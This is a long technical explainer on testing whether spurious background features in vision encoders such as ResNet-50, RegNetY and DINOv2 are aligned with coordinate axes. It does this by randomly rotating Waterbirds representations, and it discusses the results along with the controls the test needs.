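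How much this affects the selection depends on whether the code multiplies by Q from the right or the left. If it stores each representation as a row and multiplies from the right, a flipped column only reverses the sign of one new coordinate, which is harmless. If it computes Qz, a flipped column reverses the sign of an old coordinate before the mixing, so 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ becomes 0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂, a different direction. The resulting bias is probably small, but the correction takes one line of code.

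Half of the matrices drawn this way are not strictly rotations. Orthogonal matrices form two separate families: rotations, with determinant 1, and matrices with determinant −1, which include a mirror reflection (Fasi and Robol, 2020, *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices*). The reflections do not affect the results. Reversing the sign of one new coordinate turns a reflection into a rotation without changing the selected coordinates or the predictions, because the foreground score uses absolute attributions and the classifier can reverse the coordinate's weight. The 45-degree change of axes in the two-coordinate example at the start, with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 as the new coordinates, is also a reflection.

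Partial rotations are an exception, because no continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects the identity to a reflection. In one dimension, for example, the only reflection is multiplication by −1, and half of it would be multiplication by a real number whose square is −1, which does not exist. Fasi and Robol avoid reflections by choosing the sign of the last diagonal entry of R so that Q has determinant 1.

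### Why the curves must meet when N = d

After a rotation, a linear classifier with weights Qw computes the same weighted sum as one with weights w did before, because

(Qw)·(Qz) = wᵀQᵀQz = w·z

If z = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2.6. The 45-degree change of axes turns z into (2.83, 1.41) and w into (0.99, −0.14), and the sum is still 2.6. Every classifier on z therefore has a counterpart on Qz with the same predictions, training loss and WGA.

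Training also has to find that counterpart. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls an algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all its training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. He proves this for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The predictions depend only on w·z, and the penalty is based on the squared length of w, so rotating w and z together changes neither. Ng also lists unregularised logistic regression, which Darbinyan and colleagues used, as invariant, provided that only one set of weights fits the training data best.

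That condition fails for RegNetY, which has more coordinates than there are training images, and perhaps for ResNet-50 as well. If a classifier can get every training image right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so no set of weights minimizes it. Ng adds an L2 penalty and takes the limit as it shrinks to zero, which restores the invariance. L-BFGS also helps in practice because, if it starts from zero weights, it takes matching steps in both bases, apart from rounding errors. Small differences can still arise if its stopping rule uses the largest entry of the gradient, since that depends on the basis.

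The curves of WGA against N for native and rotated coordinates must therefore meet at N = d, which provides a check on the code. If they don't meet, the code may have rotated the training images but not the test images, or drawn a new matrix for each set. This check may not catch a Q that isn't orthogonal, because any invertible matrix leaves the predictions unchanged when the best weights are unique. A separate check that QᵀQ is the identity matrix is therefore useful.

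When N is below d, the curves can differ, depending on how one chooses the coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions along which the data vary most, and these are the same before and after a rotation. Selection by PCA would therefore show no rotation gap in any encoder, even one with axis-aligned features. The foreground score can show a gap because it ranks individual coordinates.

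An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, also depends on the basis. A 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which raises their absolute sum from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of their squares at 1. In 2,048 dimensions, a random rotation raises the absolute sum of a single-coordinate classifier from 1 to about 36, so the same decision rule receives a much larger penalty.

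Ng trained classifiers on 100 examples in which only one input determined the label. As he added irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 1,000 inputs, the error stayed very low with an L1 penalty but approached 50%, no better than guessing, with an L2 penalty. He also proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples a rotationally invariant algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the number needed with an L1 penalty grows only about logarithmically. The L1 classifier has this advantage because the relevant information lies along one axis, so rotating the inputs first would remove it. Comparing L1 classifiers trained on native and rotated representations would therefore also test for alignment, and would not require bird masks.

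### What happens to the foreground scores

Because the attribution method is linear, the attribution map of a rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of the original coordinates' maps, with a row of Q as the weights. We take absolute values after summing. Adding Q to the encoder as an extra layer and rerunning the attribution gives the same maps, since Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to give the same attributions for networks that compute the same function.

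Suppose an encoder has one bird coordinate and one background coordinate, and every pixel within a region has the same attribution:

| Coordinate | Bird pixels | Background pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |

In the native basis, keeping the better of the two coordinates means keeping z₁ and deleting nearly all the background information. After the 45-degree rotation, both coordinates score exactly 0, and either choice keeps as much of the background as of the bird. Selection is now useless, even though the encoder is no worse than before and a classifier with both coordinates would still separate bird from background perfectly well.

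Smaller rotations partly reduce the size of the scores, to +0.64 and −0.78 at 15 degrees and +0.33 and −0.40 at 30 degrees. A 90-degree rotation only swaps the two coordinates and flips the sign of one, so the scores return to 0.9 in size. With 2,048 coordinates, a random rotation has a negligible chance of coming close to just reordering them.

Suppose instead that the encoder's own coordinates have the attributions in the last two rows of the table, so both score 0. The same change of axes then produces one coordinate with 1.0 on the bird and 0.1 on the background, and another with 0.1 on the bird and 1.0 on the background. Selection fails in the native basis but succeeds in the rotated one. This happens with the encoder that outputs y + b and y − b, where y is the bird and b the background. Rotation therefore harms selection if the features were aligned with the axes to begin with, but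 can help if they were not.

In practice, a random rotation almost never helps this much. For any fixed direction in 2,048 dimensions, such as the background's, even the closest new axis typically has a share of only about 0.6%. If an encoder's features are already spread across many coordinates, a random rotation will therefore leave them spread out, and the two WGA curves should look alike.

For an encoder of any size, one can work out the average score after rotation. Let a be the list of a pixel's attributions for all d old coordinates. Its attribution for a new coordinate is q·a, where q is a row of Q. Each row, taken by itself, is a random direction of length 1, so the expected absolute value of q·a depends only on the length of a, written ‖a‖. For large d, it is about √(2/(πd)) × ‖a‖. Averaging over pixels gives, for one image,

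expected score ≈ √(2/(πd)) × (mean of ‖a‖ over bird pixels − mean of ‖a‖ over background pixels)

This expression is the same for every new coordinate, so all the rotated coordinates have the same expected score over random draws of Q, however different the native scores were. In the two-coordinate example, ‖a‖ is the same for bird and background pixels, so the expected score is 0.

Once Q is drawn, the actual scores differ because some rows happen to give more weight to coordinates that depend on the bird. The ranking of rotated coordinates can therefore still carry some information, and a classifier trained on the top N may do better than one trained on N rotated coordinates picked at random.

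Rotation also evens out differences in scale between coordinates. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, both have a variance of 5 after a 45-degree rotation. With many coordinates, each rotated coordinate has a variance near the average of the original variances. Part of the spread in native foreground scores may come from scale alone, and a rotation removes that part along with any real alignment.

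### How much of a feature survives in N coordinates

If the ranking of rotated coordinates carried no information, the N selected coordinates would keep, on average, N/d of the squared length of any fixed direction. This is because the direction's shares in the d new coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each has an expected value of 1/d. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains this standard result about random projections with the same kind of argument. For N = 100, the expected share is 4.9% in ResNet-50, 1.4% in RegNetY and 13% in DINOv2.

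The surviving share in a single draw is rarely far from its average. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) shows that, for β above 1, the probability that the share exceeds β times its average is at most exp(N(1 − β + ln β)/2). For β below 1, the same expression bounds the probability that the share falls below β times its average. With N = 100 in ResNet-50, the share lies between 2.9% and 7.3% in at least 98.7% of draws.

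Even with a share of 4.9%, a classifier on 100 uninformatively chosen rotated coordinates can have a WGA well above zero. The bird's direction, the background's direction and the distances between images all shrink by roughly the same factor, so the classifier works with a small and somewhat distorted copy of the full representation, in which the bird and the background have about their original proportions.

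Picking 100 native coordinates at random would also keep 4.9% of any direction on average, but the amount kept can vary much more. If the background lies along a single coordinate, the selection has a 4.9% chance of keeping all of it and otherwise keeps none. Selecting by a foreground score that ranks this coordinate near the bottom removes the background every time, and keeps the bird if the bird's own coordinates rank near the top. After a random rotation, each of the 2,048 coordinates contains a little of both the background and the bird, so no choice of 100 made without regard to the background can separate them as cleanly.

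## What the test found in ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2

Darbinyan and colleagues ran the test on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNetY, and on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In the convolutional networks, keeping only the coordinates with the highest foreground scores raised WGA, but this worked less well after a random rotation. In DINOv2, it didn't clearly raise WGA in either basis. They concluded that spurious features are partly aligned with the axes in the convolutional networks, and they found no sign of distinctly spurious neurons in DINOv2. The evidence for partial alignment is stronger in ResNet-50 than in RegNetY, and the results can't show why DINOv2 differs.

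### The three encoders

ResNet-50 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into labelled classes. RegNetY first learned to predict the hashtags that people had attached to photographs on social media, in a training stage called SWAG ("Supervised Weakly through hashtAGs"). Researchers call this weak supervision because hashtags are noisy labels. RegNetY then learned the ImageNet classes. The width of 7,392 coordinates is that of RegNetY-128GF, a very large RegNetY network.

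DINOv2 learned from images alone. During training, the network received different crops of the same image and had to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. This task didn't specify whether the bird or the lake behind it mattered. The version tested, ViT-B/14, is the second smallest of four and uses patches 14 pixels wide.

| | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
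| Architecture | Convolutional | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Training signal | ImageNet classes | Hashtags, then ImageNet classes | Other views of the same image |
| Training images | 1.3 million | Billions, then 1.3 million | 142 million |
| Coordinates | 2,048 | 7,392 | 768 |
| Last step before the output | Set negative values to zero, then average over the image | Same as ResNet-50 | LayerNorm |

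### Deleting coordinates in the native basis

These are the main results, in percent. "Best" means the coordinates with the highest foreground scores.

| Encoder | Coordinates | WGA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | All 2,048 | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 83.1 ± 1.2 |
| | Best 100 | 67.7 ± 1.3 | 88.0 ± 0.3 |
| | Best 300 after rotation | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 81.4 ± 1.1 |
| | Upper bound | 82.9 ± 3.9 | 92.3 ± 0.7 |
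| RegNetY | All 7,392 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |
| | Best 350 | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 94.9 ± 0.3 |
| | Best 350 after rotation | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 93.5 ± 0.8 |
| | Upper bound | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 98.4 ± 0.3 |
| DINOv2 | All 768 | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| | Best 100 | 79.8 ± 0.6 | 92.1 ± 0.6 |
| | Best 100 after rotation | 76.6 ± 2.4 | 92.1 ± 0.1 |
| | Best 700 | 88.6 ± 0.6 | 96.3 ± 0.3 |
| | Best 700 after rotation | 89.2 ± 1.9 | 96.3 ± 0.4 |
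| | Upper bound | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 98.3 ± 0.1 |

Except for the upper bounds, each figure is the mean over five classifiers, followed by the standard deviation. For each classifier, Darbinyan and colleagues drew a new training set of 4,795 images from the original one, with replacement. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the original images, so each classifier was trained on only about 35 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This probably lowers WGA a little compared with training on the full set.

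The upper bounds estimate how well a linear classifier could do if the background didn't predict the label. Darbinyan and colleagues computed them from the test set, in which each class appears equally often on land and on water. They split the set into five parts of 1,000 images (the set has 5,794, so either 1,000 is rounded or some images went unused). They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeated this for each part, and averaged the five WGAs.

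Classifiers can exceed these bounds. A part of 1,000 images has only about 111 waterbirds on each background, so chance can move a group's accuracy by several points, and taking the lowest of four noisy accuracies pulls the average down. The classifiers were also trained on three and a half times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues trained a new last layer on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and reached 88.2%, above the bound of 82.9%.

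In ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 coordinates raised WGA by 7.5 points, a third of the distance to the upper bound, and also raised plain accuracy. In RegNetY, keeping the best 350 raised WGA by 4.5 points, about 40% of the distance, while plain accuracy barely changed. In Darbinyan and colleagues' plots of WGA against the number of coordinates kept, selection helped ResNet-50 up to about 260 coordinates and RegNetY up to at least 1,000, each about 13% of the encoder's total.

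Keeping only the best 100 of DINOv2's coordinates (13%) lowered WGA by 8.7 points and accuracy by 3.8. This is the clearest contrast between the encoders in the experiment, and it doesn't involve a rotation. The small number of coordinates doesn't explain the drop by itself, because 100 were enough for ResNet-50.

A comparison with PCA supports the same conclusion. Darbinyan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the first 20 principal components of each representation. WGA was 51.3% in ResNet-50, 74.6% in RegNetY and 80.6% in DINOv2, all well below the WGA with all coordinates. They explain that the principal components usually contain spurious features too. In ResNet-50, the 100 best-scoring coordinates beat the 20 principal components by 16 points. But in DINOv2 the components did about as well as the coordinates, and their plain accuracy was higher (93.7% against 92.1%). So a small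 number of directions in DINOv2 can hold most of what a classifier needs to recognise the birds, but the foreground score doesn't find coordinates that hold it as compactly.

### After the rotation

In ResNet-50, the best 300 rotated coordinates had a WGA of 55.8%, lower than that of the full representation. In RegNetY, the best 350 had 85.6%, compared with 88.0% before the rotation. Darbinyan and colleagues report from the curves that the rotation made results significantly worse for N up to 250 in ResNet-50 and up to 150 in RegNetY, and that the difference was much smaller in DINOv2.

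The researchers infer that the directions responsible for spurious features are aligned with the axes in ResNet-50 and RegNetY. They were not surprised that rotation made little difference in DINOv2, because selection had already failed in its native basis and rotation could not make it much worse.

Darbinyan and colleagues call the representations "relatively axis-aligned" but say the alignment is too weak for deleting coordinates to remove the spurious features. Even with its best 100 coordinates, ResNet-50 remained 15 points below its upper bound.

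### How well the numbers support the conclusion

The 11.9-point difference between the two ResNet-50 results can't be attributed to rotation alone, because the native result uses 100 coordinates and the rotated one uses 300. The paper doesn't explain why. Each row may use the N that worked best, in which case 100 rotated coordinates did no better than 55.8% and the rotation gap at N = 100 is at least 11.9 points. If 300 was an arbitrary choice, the gap at N = 100 could be smaller. At N = 300, the gap is probably about 4 points or less, because selection stops helping at about N = 260 and the native WGA should therefore be near or below the baseline of 60.2%.

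RegNetY has results for the same N in both bases, and so does DINOv2. The last column combines the two standard deviations, treating the native and rotated results as independent:

| Encoder | N | Share of coordinates | Rotation gap | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY | 350 | 5% | +2.4 | 2.0 |
| DINOv2 | 100 | 13% | +3.2 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 | 700 | 91% | −0.6 | 2.0 |

The gap in DINOv2 at N = 100 is at least as large as the one in RegNetY at N = 350, and both are only slightly larger than their combined spread. These figures alone give no reason to call RegNetY aligned and DINOv2 not. If each pair of results used the same five resampled training sets, the gaps could be more certain than the table suggests, but the paper doesn't give the individual results. The figures for N = 700 add little, because the native and rotated curves have to meet at N = 768.

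Plain accuracy separates the two encoders slightly better than WGA does. The rotation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in RegNetY at N = 350, while in DINOv2 at N = 100 it was 92.1% in both bases. Accuracy is less noisy than WGA because it depends on all 5,794 test images, whereas WGA can depend on as few as 642. But accuracy measures reliance on the background less directly.

The contrast therefore rests mainly on the curves at small N, for which the paper gives no numerical values. For both convolutional networks, the table gives rotated results only for N above the range where Darbinyan and colleagues found a significant difference. That range ends at 150 coordinates for RegNetY, only 2% of the total, but extends to 12% for ResNet-50, so the evidence for alignment is broader in ResNet-50.

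In RegNetY, the best 350 rotated coordinates still had a WGA 2.1 points above that of the full representation. Selection without rotation gained 4.5 points, so only 2.4 points of that gain appear to depend on the native axes. One likely reason for the rest is that using fewer coordinates reduces overfitting in any basis. In ResNet-50, however, selection after rotation did worse than no selection.

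### How much depends on the classifier

Other ways of training the classifier can raise WGA as much as deleting coordinates does. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, trained linear classifiers on 18 frozen networks, including ResNet-50 and RegNetY-128GF with SWAG and ImageNet training. They used all the coordinates:

| Encoder | All coordinates, Darbinyan and colleagues | Best coordinates, Darbinyan and colleagues | All coordinates, Mehta and colleagues |
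|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| RegNetY | 83.5 | 88.0 | 87.4 |

Mehta and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 32 images. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the one with the highest WGA. Darbinyan and colleagues used L-BFGS without a penalty and resampled the training set. Any of these differences could have contributed. Some of the rise after selection may come from reduced overfitting rather than from removing the background.

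Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain one way the classifier can come to rely more on the background than on the bird. Suppose the background varies along one direction with a standard deviation of 5, and the bird along another with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.2 on the background direction then has the same effect on the weighted sum as a weight of 1 on the bird direction. A penalty on squared weights is therefore 25 times as large for using the bird (1 versus 0.04). A similar tendency arises without a penalty if gradient descent can separate the classes completely, because it then approaches the classifier with the widest margin.

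Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the representation so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated, and it needs no group labels. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, it raised WGA by 13.5 points. Standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately and therefore depends on the axes, lowered WGA by about 10 points. The effect may differ in an encoder that has never trained on Waterbirds, and whitening helps only if the spurious feature has more variance than the core feature. In a text dataset where the spurious feature was the presence of negation words, whitening made no significant difference.

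### Why one transformer can't show what self-supervision does

DINOv2 differs from the other two encoders in its architecture, training images, number of coordinates and last step as well as in its training signal, and any of these could affect alignment. The test therefore can't show that supervised training aligns spurious features with the axes and self-supervised training doesn't. Studies that varied fewer of these factors at a time show how misleading such a comparison can be, although they measured WGA or attention rather than alignment.

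In experiments by Mehta and colleagues, the training images had a large effect on worst-group accuracy (WGA). RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network, reached 64.6% after training on ImageNet alone and 83.1% after SWAG and ImageNet. The transformer ViT-B/16 reached 65.3% and 77.8% with the same training. Because the transformer did only slightly better in the first case and worse in the second, DINOv2's high baseline is unlikely to come only from its being a transformer.

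Which architecture does better can even depend on the pretraining images, so comparing architectures with only one pretraining dataset can be misleading. Ghosal and colleagues compared vision transformers with BiT networks, a variant of ResNet, after fine-tuning all of their weights on Waterbirds. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 89.3%, 14 points ahead of the smallest BiT network at 75.1%. With pretraining on ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as many images, the same transformer architecture reached only 44.6%, 19 points behind the BiT network at 63.5%.

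In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied **the training signal** used to pretrain ResNet-50 encoders. They trained linear classifiers on equal numbers of images from each group, so their results are comparable to the upper bounds above, not the baselines. WGA was 84.3% with supervised ImageNet training, 78.8% with SimCLR and 79.3% with SimSiam. SimCLR and SimSiam are self-supervised methods that train a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Self-supervision made the birds somewhat harder to classify in this architecture.

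Hamidieh and colleagues suggest this may be because the alterations, such as random crops, destroy information about the bird more often than information about the background. To measure this, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of Waterbirds groups apart and tested them on altered images. The error rate was 25.3% when the groups differed only in the class of bird and 11.2% when they differed only in background. A network that learns to ignore these alterations could therefore learn to group images by background. DINOv2's training also uses crops, but it has far more images and a different objective, so the result need not be the same.

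In a small transformer, self-supervision had a much more favourable effect on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different patches. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) compared DeiT-S/16, trained on ImageNet labels, with DINO ViT-S/16, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2 with the same architecture and training images as DeiT-S/16. In Waterbirds images, 39% of DeiT's last-layer attention fell inside the box around the bird, compared with 69% of DINO's. Attention peaked inside the box in 16% of images for DeiT and 94% for DINO.

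None of these studies rotated a representation. An encoder can have a high WGA with its features spread over all coordinates, or a low WGA with the background confined to one. To find out what affects alignment, one could run the rotation test on pairs of encoders that differ in fewer respects:

| Pair | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised or SimSiam | Training signal | Architecture, images, width, last step |
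| DeiT-S/16 or DINO ViT-S/16 | Training signal | Architecture, images, width, last step |
| Supervised ResNet-50 or DeiT-S/16 | Architecture, width, last step | Labels, images |

If self-supervision prevents alignment, the rotation gap should be smaller in the SimSiam network than in the supervised ResNet-50. If the transformer architecture or its last step prevents it, the supervised DeiT-S/16 should have little or no gap either. Both explanations could be true. Even these pairs are not perfectly matched, because their training recipes differ in details such as the number of passes through the data.

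*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) compares a supervised RegNet, RG-64gf, with networks pretrained without labels. A self-supervised network of the same design would give a third test of the training signal, at a much larger scale.

### How far newer encoders rely on the background

If a classifier doesn't rely much on the background, deleting background coordinates can't raise its WGA much, even if the background features are axis-aligned. With all coordinates, DINOv2 ViT-B/14's WGA was only 6 points below its upper bound, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50. So the failure of selection to raise WGA is weaker evidence against alignment in DINOv2 than it would be in ResNet-50, though DINOv2's 8.7-point drop in WGA at N = 100 still needs an explanation.

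Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, ran into a similar problem. They had planned to use Waterbirds to measure how well a method separates spurious features from others in three encoders of the base size: DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They dropped the measure because the encoders did "not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". They give no accuracies, but their formula helps explain the problem:

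score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

If the correlation does little harm, the denominator is small and the score is unstable. The accuracies from Darbinyan and colleagues give a denominator of 9.2 points for ResNet-50 but only 2.4 for DINOv2. A one-point random error in the numerator would change the score by 0.11 for ResNet-50 and by 0.42 for DINOv2. The formula also uses plain accuracy, which understates reliance on the background. The corresponding difference in WGA for DINOv2 is 6.1 points. So the remark by Dhimoila and colleagues is compatible with a moderate dependence on the background. The remark also applies to all three encoders, so self-supervision isn't the only kind of training that can produce a weak dependence.

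The dependence is much stronger in the smallest DINOv2. Rammohan and colleagues trained ordinary linear classifiers on whole Waterbirds images, and also retrained the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group:

| DINOv2 size | Parameters | WGA, ordinary training | WGA, balanced training | Attention inside the bird's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7 | 90.4 | 82% |
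| ViT-B | 86 million | not reported | 94.0 | 76% |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8 | 96.4 | 61% |

The 94.0% for ViT-B is close to the upper bound of 94.6% that Darbinyan and colleagues found by a different method. Balanced training raised WGA by almost 18 points in ViT-S, so its features contained the information about the bird, but the ordinary classifier gave the background too much weight. ViT-S is therefore a better candidate for the rotation test than ViT-B, because successful selection could raise its WGA much more.

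Removing the background before encoding the image gave similar results. When Rammohan and colleagues used small crops around the areas with the most attention, WGA in ViT-S rose from 72.7% to 80.4%. In ViT-G, a crop centred on the annotated bird raised it only from 92.8% to 93.8%. Small crops also discard detail about the bird, so these gains may understate the background's harm.

Larger DINOv2 models have less of their attention on the bird, yet the classifier depends less on the background. Attention and attribution are different measures, but the foreground score has the same weakness because it also depends only on location.

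Results from Rammohan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's high-norm tokens may also occur in ViT-B, although Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the larger models. In versions without the extra "register" tokens for global information, Rammohan and colleagues saw attention move off the bird even in ViT-B, starting at layer 9, which they attribute to high-norm background tokens. If they are right, such tokens could have affected the ViT-B/14 in the rotation test after all.

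Encoders trained on images and captions can depend heavily on the background. They can classify an image "zero-shot", by comparing it with a written description of each class. Rammohan and colleagues found that OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer, had a WGA of 46.9% and an average accuracy of 73.5%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports almost the same figures, 47.2% and 75.3%, for ConvNeXt, a convolutional CLIP model. Neither model was trained on Waterbirds, so its skewed training set can't be responsible. Some of the errors may come from the descriptions, because "waterbird" is an unusual category. But cropping the images around the most attended area raised the transformer's WGA to 64.5%, so the background accounts for a good part of them.

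The evidence is less direct for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on its largest model (about 7 billion parameters) identifies the species in CUB with 92.4% accuracy. The species is therefore easy to read from the model's representation, but this accuracy doesn't measure how much a classifier would rely on the background when background and label are correlated. Rammohan and colleagues found that the share of attention inside the bird's bounding box fell from 77% in the smallest DINOv3 model to 58% in the largest, the same trend as in DINOv2.

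No one appears to have published a repeat of the rotation test on DINOv3 or any other newer encoder, so the only direct measurements of the rotation gap for spurious features are still the 2023 ones on ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2.

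## What a rotation gap shows and which controls it needs

From the rotation gaps in ResNet-50 and RegNetY, Darbinyan and colleagues infer that the directions responsible for spurious features lie along the axes. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the native basis, keeping the N coordinates with the highest foreground scores raises WGA.
2. After a random rotation, the same selection raises WGA less, or lowers it.
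3. A rotation changes the axes and nothing else.
4. Therefore, the background lies along the native axes.

Step 3 is mathematically certain. Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and they are best supported for ResNet-50 at small N. Together, the three steps show only that this selection rule works better on the native axes than on random ones. An axis-aligned background would explain that, but so would several other things.

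### The bird could be the aligned feature

Suppose two encoders each have 101 coordinates, all somewhat noisy. In encoder A, the bird lies along one coordinate and the background is spread evenly over the other 100. In encoder B, it's the other way round. We keep the 10 coordinates with the highest foreground scores. The table shows how much of each direction's squared length remains, assuming that the ranking works in the native basis and carries no information after the rotation:

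| | Bird kept | Background kept |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, native | 100% | 9% |
| Encoder B, native | 10% | 0% |
| Either encoder, rotated | about 10% | about 10% |

In both encoders, the bird stands out more clearly from the background before the rotation, so both should have a positive rotation gap, even though only B has an axis-aligned background.

Deleting a few of the lowest-scoring coordinates distinguishes A from B. In B, deleting the single lowest-scoring coordinate removes the whole background and leaves the bird intact. In A, the same deletion removes only 1% of the background, so WGA should barely change.

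The published curves suggest that ResNet-50 is more like encoder A, with some unusually clean bird coordinates at the top of the ranking. Selection raised its WGA only when about 260 coordinates or fewer remained, so deleting even the worst 1,700 didn't help. If a few coordinates at the bottom of the ranking had held the difference between land and water, deleting those should have been enough. This is only weak evidence, because the background could also occupy many hundreds of coordinates, the score could rank those coordinates too high, or the unpenalised classifier could amplify faint traces of the background in whatever remains.

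Decoding is a more direct check. One trains a new classifier to predict land or water from the coordinates that the selection kept, and another from those it dropped. In encoder B, the first should do no better than chance and the second very well. In encoder A, the kept coordinates should reveal the background about as well as any other 10 would. Two precautions are necessary:

- The training images should come equally from all four groups. Otherwise, a classifier can "predict" the background by recognising the bird.
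- The kept and dropped sets differ greatly in size (100 and 1,948 in ResNet-50), so each needs comparing with random sets of the same size.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, made a similar comparison with an encoder for microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers to tell genetically altered cells from unaltered ones and ranked the coordinates by how useful they were for this task. They then divided the classifiers' score with the top quarter of the coordinates by their score with the rest and subtracted 1, so a value of 0 would mean that the top quarter is no better than the rest.

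| Representation | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Encoder's own coordinates | 0.163 |
| Whitened with PCA | 0.332 |
| Whitened, then randomly rotated | 0.287 |

Even random axes gave a sizeable value, because ranking puts the most useful coordinates first in any basis. A value for the encoder's native coordinates therefore means little without one for rotated coordinates. The native coordinates had the lowest value, but Nelson and colleagues whitened the data before rotating it, so the comparison isn't like for like. A fair test would process the data the same way for both bases.

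Their decision-tree classifiers also suggest a rotation test that doesn't require choosing N. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes matters even when the trees can use every coordinate. Rotating the whitened data lowered performance for five of the six genes studied, for example from 0.811 to 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Scenery in general, or land and water?

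The foreground score doesn't distinguish land from water, so a rotation gap could also mean that the native axes separate birds from scenery while the difference between land and water is spread over many axes.

To check this, one can repeat the test with a score built from the background label. For each coordinate, and separately for waterbirds and landbirds, subtract the mean on land from the mean on water. Average the two differences and divide by the coordinate's standard deviation within groups. Take a coordinate with these means and a standard deviation of 1:

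| | On water | On land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Landbirds | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

This coordinate's score is 0.5. Bird type doesn't affect the score, because each comparison stays within one type. With the group sizes in the Waterbirds training set, the standard error is about 0.08, mostly because there are only 56 waterbirds on land. Among 2,048 coordinates with no real difference, chance could produce scores of up to about 0.3, so 0.5 would be noteworthy. The next step is to delete the coordinates with the largest absolute scores, in the native basis and after rotation, and compare WGA.

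The same differences also give a measure of alignment that needs no bird classifier. This measure is the share of the sum of squared differences over all coordinates that comes from the 100 largest squares. For a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, this share is about 27%, so only a share well above that indicates concentration. Standardising the coordinates in both bases prevents a few with large values from dominating the sum.

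### Why a gap of zero proves little

If the foreground score is pure noise, selection will fail both in the native basis and after rotation, so the gap will be near zero however well the background lines up with the axes. This could happen with DINOv2, because there is evidence that attribution maps are noisy in vision transformers.

Random subsets make this visible. Draw many sets of N coordinates without looking at the scores, train a classifier on each, and average their WGAs. Do this in both bases. Here is an invented example with N = 100:

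| | Native | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Best 100 by score | 68 | 57 |
| Random 100, average | 60 | 56 |
| Advantage of the score | 8 | 1 |

The rotation gap is 68 − 57 = 11 points. Of these, 7 arise because the score is more useful in the native basis (8 − 1). The other 4 are the difference between random subsets in the two bases (60 − 56). Random subsets can perform differently across bases if, for example, the native coordinates have very unequal scales or many of them duplicate one another. The gap could therefore be positive even if the score were useless.

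Random subsets would also show how much of a rise in WGA comes from reduced overfitting. They take little work because they require no attribution maps. Darbinyan and colleagues don't report any, so it is unclear whether the best 100 coordinates of DINOv2, which reached a WGA of 79.8%, were any better than 100 random ones.

If the score has no advantage in either basis, one still has to find out whether the score or the encoder is responsible. A planted coordinate can settle this:

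1. Train a linear classifier to predict the background from all coordinates, using equal numbers of images from each group.
2. Scale its weights so that their squares add up to 1. They now define a direction that separates land from water.
3. Draw a random rotation in which this direction is one of the new axes.
4. Compute the foreground scores and see where that axis ranks.

A working score should rank the planted background axis near the bottom. If the axis ranks in the middle, the score can't find the background even when one coordinate separates land from water, and we can't infer anything about the native axes from a failed selection. A bird axis planted the same way should rank near the top. The check takes little extra compute because it can reuse the existing attribution maps.

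### How large must a gap be?

A group accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. The two waterbird groups in the test set have 642 images each, so at a WGA of 68% the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/642) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

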